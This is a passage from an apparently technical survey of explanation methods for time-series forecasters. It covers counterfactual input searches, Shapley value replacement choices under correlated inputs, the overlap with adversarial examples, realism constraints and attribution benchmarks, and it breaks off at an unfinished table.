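The comparison between ForecastCF and ConTex depends heavily on the targets each study set for the search. Wang and colleagues built each target band around the median of the window they were changing. Voets and colleagues took their targets from the 50th to 95th percentiles of the forecaster's predictions across the whole dataset, and applied the same targets to every window.

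Suppose one cash machine usually pays out 20,000 euros a day and another 60,000. If each machine's target band is set around its own median, the bands might run from 18,000 to 22,000 and from 54,000 to 66,000, and both forecasts may already fall inside them. If both forecasts must instead reach the higher band, the first machine's forecast has to roughly triple, and the same search algorithm will have a much lower validity ratio.

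The results for simple shifts of the window show how much this matters. ForecastCF had higher validity than a shift in all 24 of Wang and colleagues' cases, but lower validity in all 16 of Voets and colleagues' cases. The two studies used different forecasters, mostly different data and different shifts. Voets and colleagues added a constant that moved the window's average to the target level, which suits a target that specifies a new level.

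Voets and colleagues criticise target bands that depend on the input because they are easier to reach and obscure how hard it is to reach a fixed goal. Using the same target for all windows makes the difficulty more comparable, but many real requests are relative to the current level, such as a peak 5 percent lower than the present forecast. A shared target could also require a quiet cash machine's withdrawals to triple, a change few banks need. A validity ratio therefore means little unless the study also reports how often the original forecasts already met the target.

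Voets and colleagues set the width of the bands so that unchanged windows satisfied about half of the horizon steps at the median target. They report that this share fell to 5 percent at the 95th percentile target for one of their models forecasting cash withdrawals.

Some targets were still easy to meet after this calibration. In the M4 data, about half of the unchanged windows met the median target at every step. Choosing a suitable real window from the training data, without searching for changes, therefore gave a validity ratio of 1.000 with all four forecasters. Across all the datasets, this simple method had the best validity in 5 of the 16 combinations. It always returns a window that really occurred, but that window often differs from the original in nearly every cell.

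### Speeding up a road in California

Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting*, applied a counterfactual search to traffic on 3,169 road segments in Thousand Oaks, California. Their forecaster combines information from connected roads, then passes it through a GRU. It uses recent speeds, weather, the time, and fixed features of each road, namely its speed limit, number of lanes and number of nearby places such as restaurants and car parks.

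For one suburban segment, the forecaster predicted an average speed of 30.10 km/h between 9 and 10 a.m. on 10 January 2019. The researchers set a target of 56 km/h and allowed the search to change only the fixed features of segments along the same road. They searched with a genetic algorithm instead of derivatives.

The algorithm was set up to meet four aims: a forecast near the target, a small total change, few changed features and an input close to combinations of features found in real data. These aims conflict, so it returned a set of solutions in which improving on one aim would worsen another. The researchers then chose one by weighting the aims, giving the most weight to reaching the target. Returning a set makes the ambiguity visible, because a planner can compare several answers and see on which aims each does worse.

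The chosen solution raised the forecast to 54.65 km/h by changing 32 features. It increased the speed limit from 72 to 105.62 km/h and generally added places near the road, including restaurants and car parks. Adding such places seems unlikely to speed up real traffic. Wang, Xin and colleagues suggest that the forecaster had learned to associate them with lighter traffic, because roads in quiet residential areas may have more of these places nearby and less traffic, and the changes made the segment look more like one of those roads.

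On weekday afternoons, the search also removed a total of 19 lanes along the suburban road. The researchers' explanation is that fewer cars could then enter the road. But the forecaster may instead have learned another association, this time between narrow roads and light traffic. The search can't distinguish these explanations, because the forecast would change in the same way under either.

This problem is hard to avoid with these data. They cover a single month in which each road's fixed features stay the same, so they contain no example of a road gaining a lane or a higher speed limit. The forecaster could learn the effects of these features only from differences between roads, which also differ in many other ways. In a separate comparison, adding all the external features, including weather and time, reduced the average error only from 6.9 to 6.5 km/h. Yet changing a few of them almost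 doubled the predicted speed on this segment.

The same approach failed on a highway segment, where the target was also 56 km/h and the measured speed was about 20 km/h. Wang, Xin and colleagues conclude that the fixed features have little influence on the forecaster's highway predictions, which probably depend more on recent speeds and incoming traffic. A failed search can't prove that no solution exists, but this one still helps a developer understand what the forecaster responds to.

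Changes to one road also altered forecasts for others. The changes for the suburban road lowered predicted speeds on other segments by at most 6.9 km/h, but the changes for an urban road lowered them by as much as 21.3 km/h. A search that targets only one output can easily worsen another, so a planner would also need limits for the surrounding roads.

### Asking what would happen next

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for a different task, in which the user specifies a hypothetical situation and a model predicts what would follow. This reverses the counterfactual search, where the user chooses a forecast and gets an input. A fixed forecaster gives only one forecast for each input, so this task avoids the ambiguity of the search, although the forecast may still be wrong.

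*Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS* (Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Users can then make the trend steeper or the seasonal pattern stronger and see how the forecast changes. Its forecasting models include a convolutional one for electricity demand. Hydrologists do something similar when they add a few degrees to the temperature input of a river-flow model.

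Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* by describing the hypothetical event in words. They train a new model to forecast, for example, traffic from past traffic and a text about the coming day. Because the event never happened, there is no real outcome to compare with the forecast, so they score how well the forecast fits the text and the history. Their method builds a forecaster that can handle new events, whereas a counterfactual search explains an existing one.

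### What advice to change the past can mean

Researchers often call counterfactual inputs actionable, meaning that someone could use them to get a better outcome. Wang and colleagues give an example in which 14 days of sales are used to forecast the next 12. To get a higher forecast, they change the input so that sales are lower in the first week and higher in the last few days. They suggest that a shop could do this by raising prices at first and running a marketing campaign later.

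But the 14 days are already over. If the shop follows the pattern during the next 14 days, it will affect the forecast for the 12 days after that, not the one it wanted to change. It would also have to drive customers away in the first week to create a rising trend. This would probably raise the forecast, because the forecaster continues trends, but it could easily lower total sales.

A campaign also differs from the sales growth in the training data. Sales may rise during the campaign and fall when it ends, but a forecaster that receives only past sales can't distinguish a temporary boost from lasting growth. The counterfactual input correctly shows how higher sales would change the forecast, but not how customers would respond to the campaign.

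The same difficulty is more serious in medicine. According to *Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks* (Meyer, 2025), existing methods usually change past observations, which limits their usefulness in the clinic. A doctor can't change yesterday's blood pressure and can change today's only indirectly, through treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, 2025) argues that the smallest change is the wrong goal for clinical advice, because treatments take time and have to follow a sensible order, while a search may change a few isolated readings. Chukwu also tested several methods for classifiers and found that random noise strongly affected the results, so two nearly identical patients could receive quite different advice.

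Restricting the search can make the changes it suggests more realistic. Yan and Wang (2023), in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish actionable explanations, which change the prediction as requested, from feasible ones, which also keep fixed facts unchanged as far as possible. In their example, a model predicts from a 60-year-old's breathing that the person is awake. An unrestricted search might change the prediction to deep sleep by lowering the person's age to 50.

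Yan and Wang's method infers background factors such as age from the breathing signal and the prediction. It then keeps these factors fixed, changes the breathing signal and calculates the new prediction. The method depends on assumptions about which variables cause which. It also has to be built into a new model, so it can't explain a forecaster that a hospital already uses.

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for time series classifiers, recommends letting users mark the variables and periods they can change. It also calls for studies of whether the explanations improve people's decisions. The validity, proximity and compactness scores don't measure this, because researchers calculate them without asking anyone to use the explanations.

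A search can give more direct advice when the forecaster takes planned future inputs. A grocer can still change next week's promotions, unlike past ones, so a search could look for a promotion plan for that week that brings its sales forecast into a target band. But the forecaster would still need to have learned the effect of promotions themselves. If the grocer has always run promotions before holidays, the search may recommend a promotion in an ordinary week because the forecaster has learned the holiday's effect on sales as part of the promotion's.

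## Correlated inputs and unrealistic perturbations

If a grocer has only run promotions before holidays, its data contain no promotions in ordinary weeks. Autocorrelation leaves similar gaps in almost every time series. For example, electricity demand at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. rises and falls together, so a method that changes only one of the two readings can easily create an evening unlike any on record.

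As an extreme case, suppose that demand in the second-to-last hour of the window, $a$, has always equaled demand in the last hour, $b$. One network forecasts the next hour as $b$ and another forecasts it as $5b - 4a$. Their forecasts are identical for every window on record, so testing on past data can't distinguish them. If both readings are 9,000 megawatts, both networks forecast 9,000. If we replace $a$ with the long-run mean of 8,000, the first network still forecasts 9,000, but the second forecasts 13,000. This correctly describes how the second network responds to the altered window, but it doesn't help explain any forecast the operator has received.

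Real readings from correlated inputs are never exactly equal, so training provides some information about each input's weight. That information gets weaker the more closely the inputs move together.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) measured how correlation between inputs distorts permutation importance scores. They simulated an output as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and trained neural networks, random forests and linear models on 2,000 examples. Five of the inputs had the same weight, so shuffling any one of them should have raised the prediction error by the same amount. It did when all the inputs were independent. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, that pair scored higher than the other three in the networks and forests, and often higher than an input with a larger weight. The scores from the linear models stayed in the right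 order. Hooker and Mentch attribute the misranking to extrapolation, because shuffling produces combinations far from any training example. They point out that in a model that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling would test pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

This bias is the opposite of the one from redundancy, which makes correlated inputs look less important because the model can still use one when the other is perturbed. A score alone doesn't show which bias is larger.

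### Two readings and three models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that most attribution methods fail on autocorrelated series. Its examples use a window of two readings, $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and a forecast of the next value. In scenario I, the later reading depends on the earlier one plus independent noise, and there are two models to explain:

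$$x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$$

In scenario II there is no noise, and a third model joins $f_1$:

$$x_2 = \delta x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The bracketed term in $f_3$ is zero for every window the data source can produce, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ agree on those windows and differ everywhere else. With $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, $f_3$ is the network that forecasts $5b - 4a$.

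The paper sets two conditions for a good score. On-manifold evaluation means that the score depends only on how the model behaves on inputs the data source can produce, so two models that agree on those inputs must get the same scores. Conditional separation means that an input scores zero if it carries no further information about the forecast once we know all the other inputs. Under these conditions, $x_1$ should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and more than zero for $f_2$. The paper reports these scores for $x_1$:

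| Method | $f_1$ (uses $x_2$ only) | $f_2$ (uses both) | $f_3$ (equals $f_1$ on real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the paper | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
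| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ShapTime and TS-MULE are also perturbation methods for time series. Integrated gradients works like GradientSHAP but uses one fixed baseline instead of many background windows.

KernelSHAP's score of 0.20 for $f_3$ comes from the weight the model gives $x_1$. Multiplying out the formula gives $f_3 = (\beta + \gamma)x_2 - \gamma\delta x_1$, and the paper reports derivatives of size 0.50 for $f_2$ and 0.25 for $f_3$. For a linear model with independent replacement, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the mean. If $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, that distance averages about 0.8, which gives 0.40 for $f_2$ and 0.20 for $f_3$. KernelSHAP has therefore measured the weight of $x_1$ in $f_3$ correctly. Its score is an error only if we accept that behaviour on impossible inputs should not count.

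The paper describes Dynamask, WinIT and FIT as the most promising starting points because their replacement values stay closer to realistic data. But WinIT and FIT missed the real effect of $x_1$ in $f_2$, and a method that returned zero for every input would have matched them in this test. A value of 0.01 counts as a detection for Dynamask on $f_2$ but as a false alarm for TS-MULE on $f_1$.

### What DAG-faithfulness can certify

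The paper combines its conditions in a criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here the arrows run from input cells to forecast values. For a model that forecasts a single variable, there is an arrow from cell $x_i$ to horizon step $\tau$ if

$$x_i \not\perp \hat{y}_\tau \;\big|\; \text{all other input cells},\; \text{all other horizon steps}$$

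The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of", so the cell must still carry information about the forecast for step $\tau$ when we know everything else. To compare an explanation with this graph, we draw an arrow for every score above a threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if the resulting graph implies the same conditional independencies as the model's graph.

The paper criticises output-based tests because an explanation can pass them while misrepresenting "the model's internal reasoning structure". But its own criterion, DAG-faithfulness, doesn't involve the model's internals either, since it is defined only in terms of inputs, forecasts and the distribution of the data. Because evaluation is on-manifold, $f_1$ and $f_3$ must have the same graph, although only one of them uses $x_1$. An LSTM and a convolutional network that agreed on every realistic window would also have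 the same graph, however differently they computed their forecasts. DAG-faithfulness is therefore a form of behavioural faithfulness, limited to realistic inputs.

It also conflicts with the paper's proposed check for real data. If an explanation has no arrow from an input to the forecast, changing that input while holding the rest of the window fixed should not change the forecast. The correct graph for $f_3$ has no arrow from $x_1$, but raising $x_1$ by 1 while holding $x_2$ fixed changes the forecast by $-\gamma\delta$. A perfectly DAG-faithful explanation therefore fails the check.

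The definition has a further problem when inputs are exact copies of each other, as in scenario II. Knowing $x_1$ then means knowing $x_2$, so $x_2$ adds no information about the forecast and loses its arrow too. The definition therefore gives $f_1$ a graph with no arrows, even though its forecast is $\beta x_2$. The paper's diagram of this scenario shows an arrow from $x_2$, which contradicts the definition. Adding any amount of noise to $x_2$ restores the arrow.

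Conditioning on the other horizon steps removes real arrows in a much wider range of cases. For example, a naive forecaster might repeat the latest reading $x$ for both of the next two days, so that $\hat{y}_1 = \hat{y}_2 = x$. Once we know either forecast, the reading adds no information about the other. Both arrows therefore disappear, even though the reading completely determines both forecasts.

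This also happens when the steps are not copies of each other. Suppose that $\hat{y}_1 = 0.5x + 0.2z$ and $\hat{y}_2 = 0.3x + 0.6z$. Together, $z$ and $\hat{y}_2$ determine $x$, and therefore $\hat{y}_1$. In a linear forecaster, every input that affects two or more horizon steps loses all its arrows. For the grid operator's 24-hour forecast, that could be nearly every input. This is evidently unintended, because the paper's main illustration shows inputs with arrows to two forecast values. The paper's statement of conditional separation mentions only the other inputs, and using that version for the graph would solve the problem. The problem doesn't appear in the experiments because all three models forecast a single step.

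The paper's theory also conflicts with its results. According to a proof sketch, autocorrelation makes SHAP give $x_1$ a nonzero score in a model like $f_1$, whether it replaces missing inputs independently or conditionally, but the table shows a KernelSHAP score of 0.00. The more detailed proof in the appendix concerns a score that KernelSHAP doesn't compute, which measures how much knowing $x_1$ alone shifts the expected forecast. That score can't distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$ when $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$. The sketch is right about conditional replacement, for which the Shapley value of $x_1$ in $f_1$ is $\beta\delta(x_1 - \mu_1)/2$, where $\mu_1$ is the mean of $x_1$.

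So independent replacement violates the on-manifold condition, and conditional replacement violates conditional separation. The paper leaves open the problem of finding a method that satisfies both.

### Independent or conditional replacement

The choice between these two kinds of replacement divided researchers well before anyone applied it to forecasters. When the forecaster receives the real values $x_S$ of the cells in $S$, the payoffs are

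$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $X_{\bar{S}}$ stands for the missing cells. Independent replacement draws their values from the data without regard to the remaining cells, while conditional replacement draws only values consistent with them. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains survival predictions from patients' records over time, independent replacement shows what the model would predict if we set a reading to some value, and conditional replacement shows what it would predict for a realistic patient with that reading.

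The operator's two networks show what each approach gets wrong. Both readings are 9,000 megawatts, the mean is 8,000, and both forecasts are therefore 1,000 above average. The Shapley values, in megawatts, are:

| Network | $a$, independent | $b$, independent | $a$, conditional | $b$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0 | +1,000 | +500 | +500 |
| $5b - 4a$ | −4,000 | +5,000 | +500 | +500 |

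Independent replacement correctly distinguishes the networks, but it splits an increase of 1,000 megawatts into two huge effects in opposite directions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes the objection that such scores are implausibly large to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional replacement for risk management. Conditional replacement gives moderate scores, but it assigns half of the increase to $a$ even in the network that does not use $a$.

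Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider that last result a clear failure. Their example is a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Conditional replacement splits the credit equally between them. Janzing and colleagues argue that we should treat the numbers fed to a program as causes of its output, and distinguish them from the things in the world they describe. Someone can change one of these numbers without changing the others, even when the things they describe are correlated. The original theory behind SHAP called for conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the theory should have called for independent replacement.

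Supporters of conditional replacement respond that its scores reflect a model's dependence on the information in an input rather than its algebraic dependence on the input, a view quoted in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) recommends against off-manifold explanations altogether.

Independent replacement also makes explanations vulnerable to manipulation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models whose predictions about real people depend only on a sensitive attribute such as race. Researchers could give that attribute a Shapley value of zero by changing only how such a model responds to unrealistic inputs, so an auditor who relied on these values would miss the bias.

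Chen and colleagues showed that crediting an unused input can be helpful. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the inputs the model did use. If a lending model left out a variable that the lender is not allowed to use, such a score could reveal that the model depends on it indirectly.

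Two tests support their view that the right choice depends on the purpose. In the first, which used a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's inputs to the average one at a time, in order of their scores. The predicted risk dropped much faster with scores from independent replacement. This was close to inevitable, because the test changes one input and leaves the others alone, just as independent replacement does. The second test used real gene-expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores found more of the 40 when the model was sparse, since such a model tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. However, independent replacement worked about as well when they instead trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

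For forecasters, the choice of perturbation should depend on which changes could happen in practice. A broken thermometer sends the network a wrong reading while all the other readings stay correct. Independent replacement is the right test for an operator who worries about broken sensors, because it shows how the network responds to that unrealistic window. The response to a broken sensor is irrelevant if the operator instead wants to know which readings informed last night's forecast.

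### The cost of conditional replacement

Conditional replacement requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other, and that model can be wrong. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, offers many ways to estimate this dependence, including one for time series. Zhao and colleagues used a multivariate normal distribution to fill in deleted cells. In 22 of 72 checks on the electrical-transformer data, its predictions were worse than using each cell's training mean.

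Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, use simpler replacements suited to forecasting. One predicts the missing reading from all the other readings in the window by linear regression. With $p$ past values and the reading from $h$ steps ago missing, the replacement is

$$\hat{y}^*_{t-h} = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{i \ne h} \hat\beta_i\, y_{t-i}$$

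The score for that reading is the average squared change in the forecast, or the average rise in its squared error. The other replacement is a one-step forecast from the network itself, which needs no additional model.

Cardenas and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated series in which each value was 0.4 times the previous value minus 0.5 times the value three steps back, plus noise. They trained an LSTM on 800 values, and the scores correctly ranked the values from one and three steps back highest. But neighbouring values in this series have a correlation of only about 0.42, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods perform on hourly temperatures, which are much more strongly correlated. The main results also use only the one-step forecasts, which they chose because these gave the most stable and informative scores.

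Strong correlation is a particular problem for methods that, like this one, remove one input at a time. If the operator's network outputs $b$ as its forecast, and $a$ is nearly equal to $b$, then replacing $b$ with a prediction from $a$ barely changes the forecast, so $b$ scores near zero even though it is the only reading the network uses. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes the same bias for conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among examples whose other inputs are similar. According to the paper, the resulting score estimates how much accuracy would fall if we dropped the input and retrained the model. That is useful for deciding which sensors to buy, but it does not describe what the trained network does.

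### When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The search for one can be identical to the search for a counterfactual input. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes, both can minimise

$$d(X, X') + \lambda\, d'\big(F(X'), y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

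where $d$ measures how far the input has moved, $d'$ measures how far the output is from the target and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactual inputs and adversarial examples can still differ. An adversarial example must make the model wrong, whereas the model's output for a counterfactual input can be correct. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have counterfactual inputs, such as a 3 redrawn until it became a 9, but no adversarial examples. The two also differ, to a lesser extent, in how close they must be to the original input. A counterfactual input should be as close as possible, because any unnecessary change would look like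 part of the reason for the new output. An attacker only needs an input that is close enough.

Suppose the operator asks what input would make the network that forecasts $5b - 4a$ predict 8,500 megawatts instead of 9,000. The nearest such input by Euclidean distance raises $a$ by 49 and lowers $b$ by 61, a distance of 78. Lowering both readings to 8,500 also works and matches the record, but its distance is 707, so a search for the nearest input would never return it. If real demand usually stays close to the latest reading, the right forecast for the nearest input is about 8,939. In that case the network's forecast of 8,500 is a mistake, and the counterfactual input is an adversarial example.

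An unrealistic input is not necessarily adversarial. For the network that forecasts $b$, the nearest solution lowers $b$ to 8,500 and leaves $a$ at 9,000. No recorded window has these values, but 8,500 is a sensible forecast for such a window.

A person can look at a changed photograph and check whether a model classified it correctly, but a changed history has no real outcome to check a forecast against. The researcher has to rely on a simulation, physical laws or an expert's judgement. Without one of these, a good proximity score for a method such as ForecastCF or ConTex is ambiguous, because a very small change may be a good explanation or a sign that the network is fragile. A developer would want to know about the fragility, but a planner shouldn't act on it.

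### Keeping the changed series realistic

The simplest constraint is smoothness. In the operator's example, we can add a penalty of 100 times the squared difference between the changes to $a$ and $b$. The search then lowers $a$ by 340 and $b$ by 372, which gives a window much closer to those on record. But the penalty also discourages real jumps, such as those caused by a power cut or the start of a promotion. It also doesn't prevent a smooth change to an absurd level, such as raising every temperature in January to 35 °C.

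Forecasting windows also overlap. If a 96-hour window moves forward one hour at a time, each hourly reading appears in 96 windows. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that earlier attacks could change the same reading differently in each window, and requires the change to be consistent. Counterfactual searches that treat every window separately have the same flaw. An operator could see Tuesday's 6 p.m. demand raised to explain one forecast and lowered to explain the next.

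Another approach pulls the changed series towards real ones. Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, add a penalty for distance from the ten nearest real series in the target class. They measure this distance with a version of dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to line up similar shapes. They compared their method with M-CELS, which replaces selected time steps with values from a real series of another class. On a dataset of 56 coffee samples, both methods changed the classifier's prediction every time:

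| Measure | Kostrzewa and colleagues | M-CELS |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 5.98 | 0.53 |
| Warping distance to real series in the target class | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Share that an outlier detector judged normal | 100% | 64% |

The more realistic series thus required about eleven times as much change. The total change was larger than for M-CELS on all eight datasets. The warping distance favours the new method because its search minimises nearly the same quantity, so the outlier detector is the fairer test. The detector can still be misleading, because a third method, Glacier, also scored 100 percent on daily profiles of Italian power demand but changed the prediction in only 2.3 percent of cases.

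All of these models were classifiers. A forecaster has no target class, so a counterfactual search could instead use real windows whose forecasts already fall inside the target band. But if the nearest of these windows all came from milder weeks, the result would explain as little as replacing January with May.

Generators offer more freedom because they can produce new series that resemble the data. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each series into a few numbers and learns to rebuild realistic series from them. On radar recordings of gestures and the paths of handwritten letters, it improved plausibility by 18.7 percent over earlier methods, and people in a study found its explanations the easiest to interpret. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026), one of the few works on plausible counterfactuals for multivariate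 forecasts, uses a genetic algorithm.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., 2026) trains an autoencoder that describes each series with a small number of learned concepts. Changing a concept and decoding the result gives a new series to run through the forecaster. The paper considers an explanation faithful to the forecaster's reasoning if the forecaster's output can be predicted from it. However, the method doesn't access the forecaster's internals, and the concepts are learned by the autoencoder, so the forecaster may compute nothing that corresponds to them.

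Every generator is also limited by the data it learned from. If the operator wants to know how the forecaster would respond to a heatwave hotter than any before, a strict realism constraint would exclude the relevant input window because it lies outside that data.

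## Testing whether an attribution predicts the model's behaviour

An attribution implies a prediction about the forecaster. If yesterday's 6 p.m. temperature has the highest score in the grid operator's window, changing it should move the forecast more than changing other readings does. Researchers can't simply compare the scores with the correct ones, because nobody has a list of correct scores for a trained network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who had such a list would not need the attribution. Researchers use four indirect tests instead:

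| Test | Procedure | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | Create data in which only known cells affect the outcome, then train a network and explain it | High scores fall on cells that carry the signal |
| Deletion and insertion | Remove or restore cells in order of their scores | The ranking predicts the response to one kind of replacement |
| Retraining | Remove the top-ranked cells from all the data and train a new network | The remaining cells can't fully replace the information in the removed ones |
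| Weight randomisation | Replace the learned weights with random numbers and explain the network again | The scores depend on what the network learned |

Counterfactual inputs are easier to check than attributions, because running the forecaster once on the changed window shows whether it produces the requested forecast. Validity scores measure only whether the forecast matches that request.

### Planted signals

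*Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* describes a planted-signal test. The researchers added a price variable with a known effect to their data, then compared that effect with the SHAP values from their surrogate model. The correlation was 0.961, but correlation ignores scale, so SHAP values half as large would have given the same result. The researchers also warn that success with one added variable may not extend to the original variables, especially where they interact.

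A planted signal is a reliable test of an explanation only if the network uses that signal. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) planted a short pulse that affected the future of a series, and in some tests added a fainter, noisier copy elsewhere in the window. They counted only the original pulse as correct, and measured the chance that a randomly chosen cell from it scored higher than a randomly chosen cell from outside it. For PatchDecomp, a forecaster with a built-in explanation, this was 0.900 without the copy and 0.815 with it. Zheng and colleagues say the score fell because the forecaster used the copy. If so, the test penalised PatchDecomp for correctly identifying the copy as important to its forecast.

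The form of the planted signal can also favour one method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) scores groups of variables over segments of time, and its planted signals have the same form. The paper acknowledges that this may give its method an advantage.

### The right time step but the wrong variable

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the largest early planted-signal study of time series, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They combined ten signal layouts with seven kinds of background series to build 70 artificial datasets, mostly for two-class classification. Each sample had 50 variables and 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to every cell in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

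"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" tests ten attribution methods, including gradients, occlusion, permutation and sampled Shapley values. It applies them to four trained models: an LSTM, an LSTM with added attention to inputs from different steps, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps, whether or not it carried the signal.

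The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, removing cells in order of their scores reduced accuracy about as fast as removing them at random. An image-style convolutional network gave clear maps on the same data, and so did the temporal convolutional network when the researchers rearranged the data into a single long series. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when time and variables are both present, but they do not establish the mathematical reason.

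The methods' failure to find every planted cell is partly unsurprising because, as Ismail and colleagues recognise, a network may not need every informative cell. With Gaussian background noise of standard deviation 1, the average of three informative cells has the right sign 95.8 percent of the time. The larger signal regions contain more than 875 such cells, so a network could classify accurately while ignoring nearly all of them. The high scores for cells with no signal are therefore stronger evidence against the methods than the missed cells are.

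The proposed remedy scores time steps and variables separately. It sets all the variables at one step to zero and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. Where the change is large, it repeats the procedure for each variable and multiplies the two results. For gradients on the temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 in one layout and from 0.225 to 0.335 in another. Both scores are still far below the maximum of 1, and the method has to recompute the explanation many times.

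Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, found the same confusion of steps and variables in convolutional networks and transformers. They also placed the same short series at three positions in a larger table of random noise and compared the rankings of its cells. With permutation scores on power-demand data, the rank correlation was 0.94 for the LSTM, 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.04 for the transformer. On Italian power-demand data, it was 0.48 for the LSTM and close to zero for the convolutional network. These correlations do not show whether the rankings are correct. A method can give the same wrong ranking at every position, and a correct ranking can change with position if the network really does treat the same reading differently in different places.

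### When the method and its test share a replacement value

Ismail and colleagues found that the methods for which deleting the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy fastest often had the lowest precision and recall. A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right cells.

Deletion tests also need replacement values, and the choice can decide which method wins. The forecaster that predicts 0.6 times today's temperature plus 0.4 times yesterday's shows how. With readings of 22 °C and 20 °C, we can delete today's reading first or yesterday's first, and average the change in the forecast after one deletion and after two:

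| Replacement in the test | Average change, today deleted first | Average change, yesterday deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean (15 °C) | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Previous day's value | 2.8 | 3.8 |

A method that scores cells by replacing them with the mean ranks today's reading first and scores best on the first test, while a method that uses the previous day's value ranks yesterday's reading first and scores best on the second. For a linear forecaster, the score $w(x - r)$ is exactly the change that the test measures when it uses the same $r$, so the method is guaranteed to do well.

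An insertion test doesn't fix this. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, the rankings that do best on deletion also do best on insertion, so passing both tests is little better than passing one if the forecaster is nearly linear. In real networks, different explanations can score better on each test, but the difference may again reflect the replacement values. *BEE* (2024) found that for image classifiers, explanations calculated with normally distributed replacement values scored better on insertion, while those calculated with uniformly distributed values scored better on deletion.

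Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted deletion tests to forecasters. They measured the average change in the forecast as the top $K$ cells are removed one after another:

$$\mathrm{AOPCR}_\tau = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( F(X)_\tau - \mathbb{E}_r\big[F(X_{1:k \leftarrow r})_\tau\big] \Big)$$

Here $X_{1:k \leftarrow r}$ is the window with the $k$ top-ranked cells replaced by random values from the data. They used $K = 10$ and averaged the result over 12 horizon steps. A second measure, the ablation percentage threshold, is the share of cells that the test has to remove before the forecast changes by 10 percent. These are the results for their LSTM, starting with the cells that raise the forecast most:

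| Data | Ranking | Average change (higher is better) | Share removed (lower is better) |
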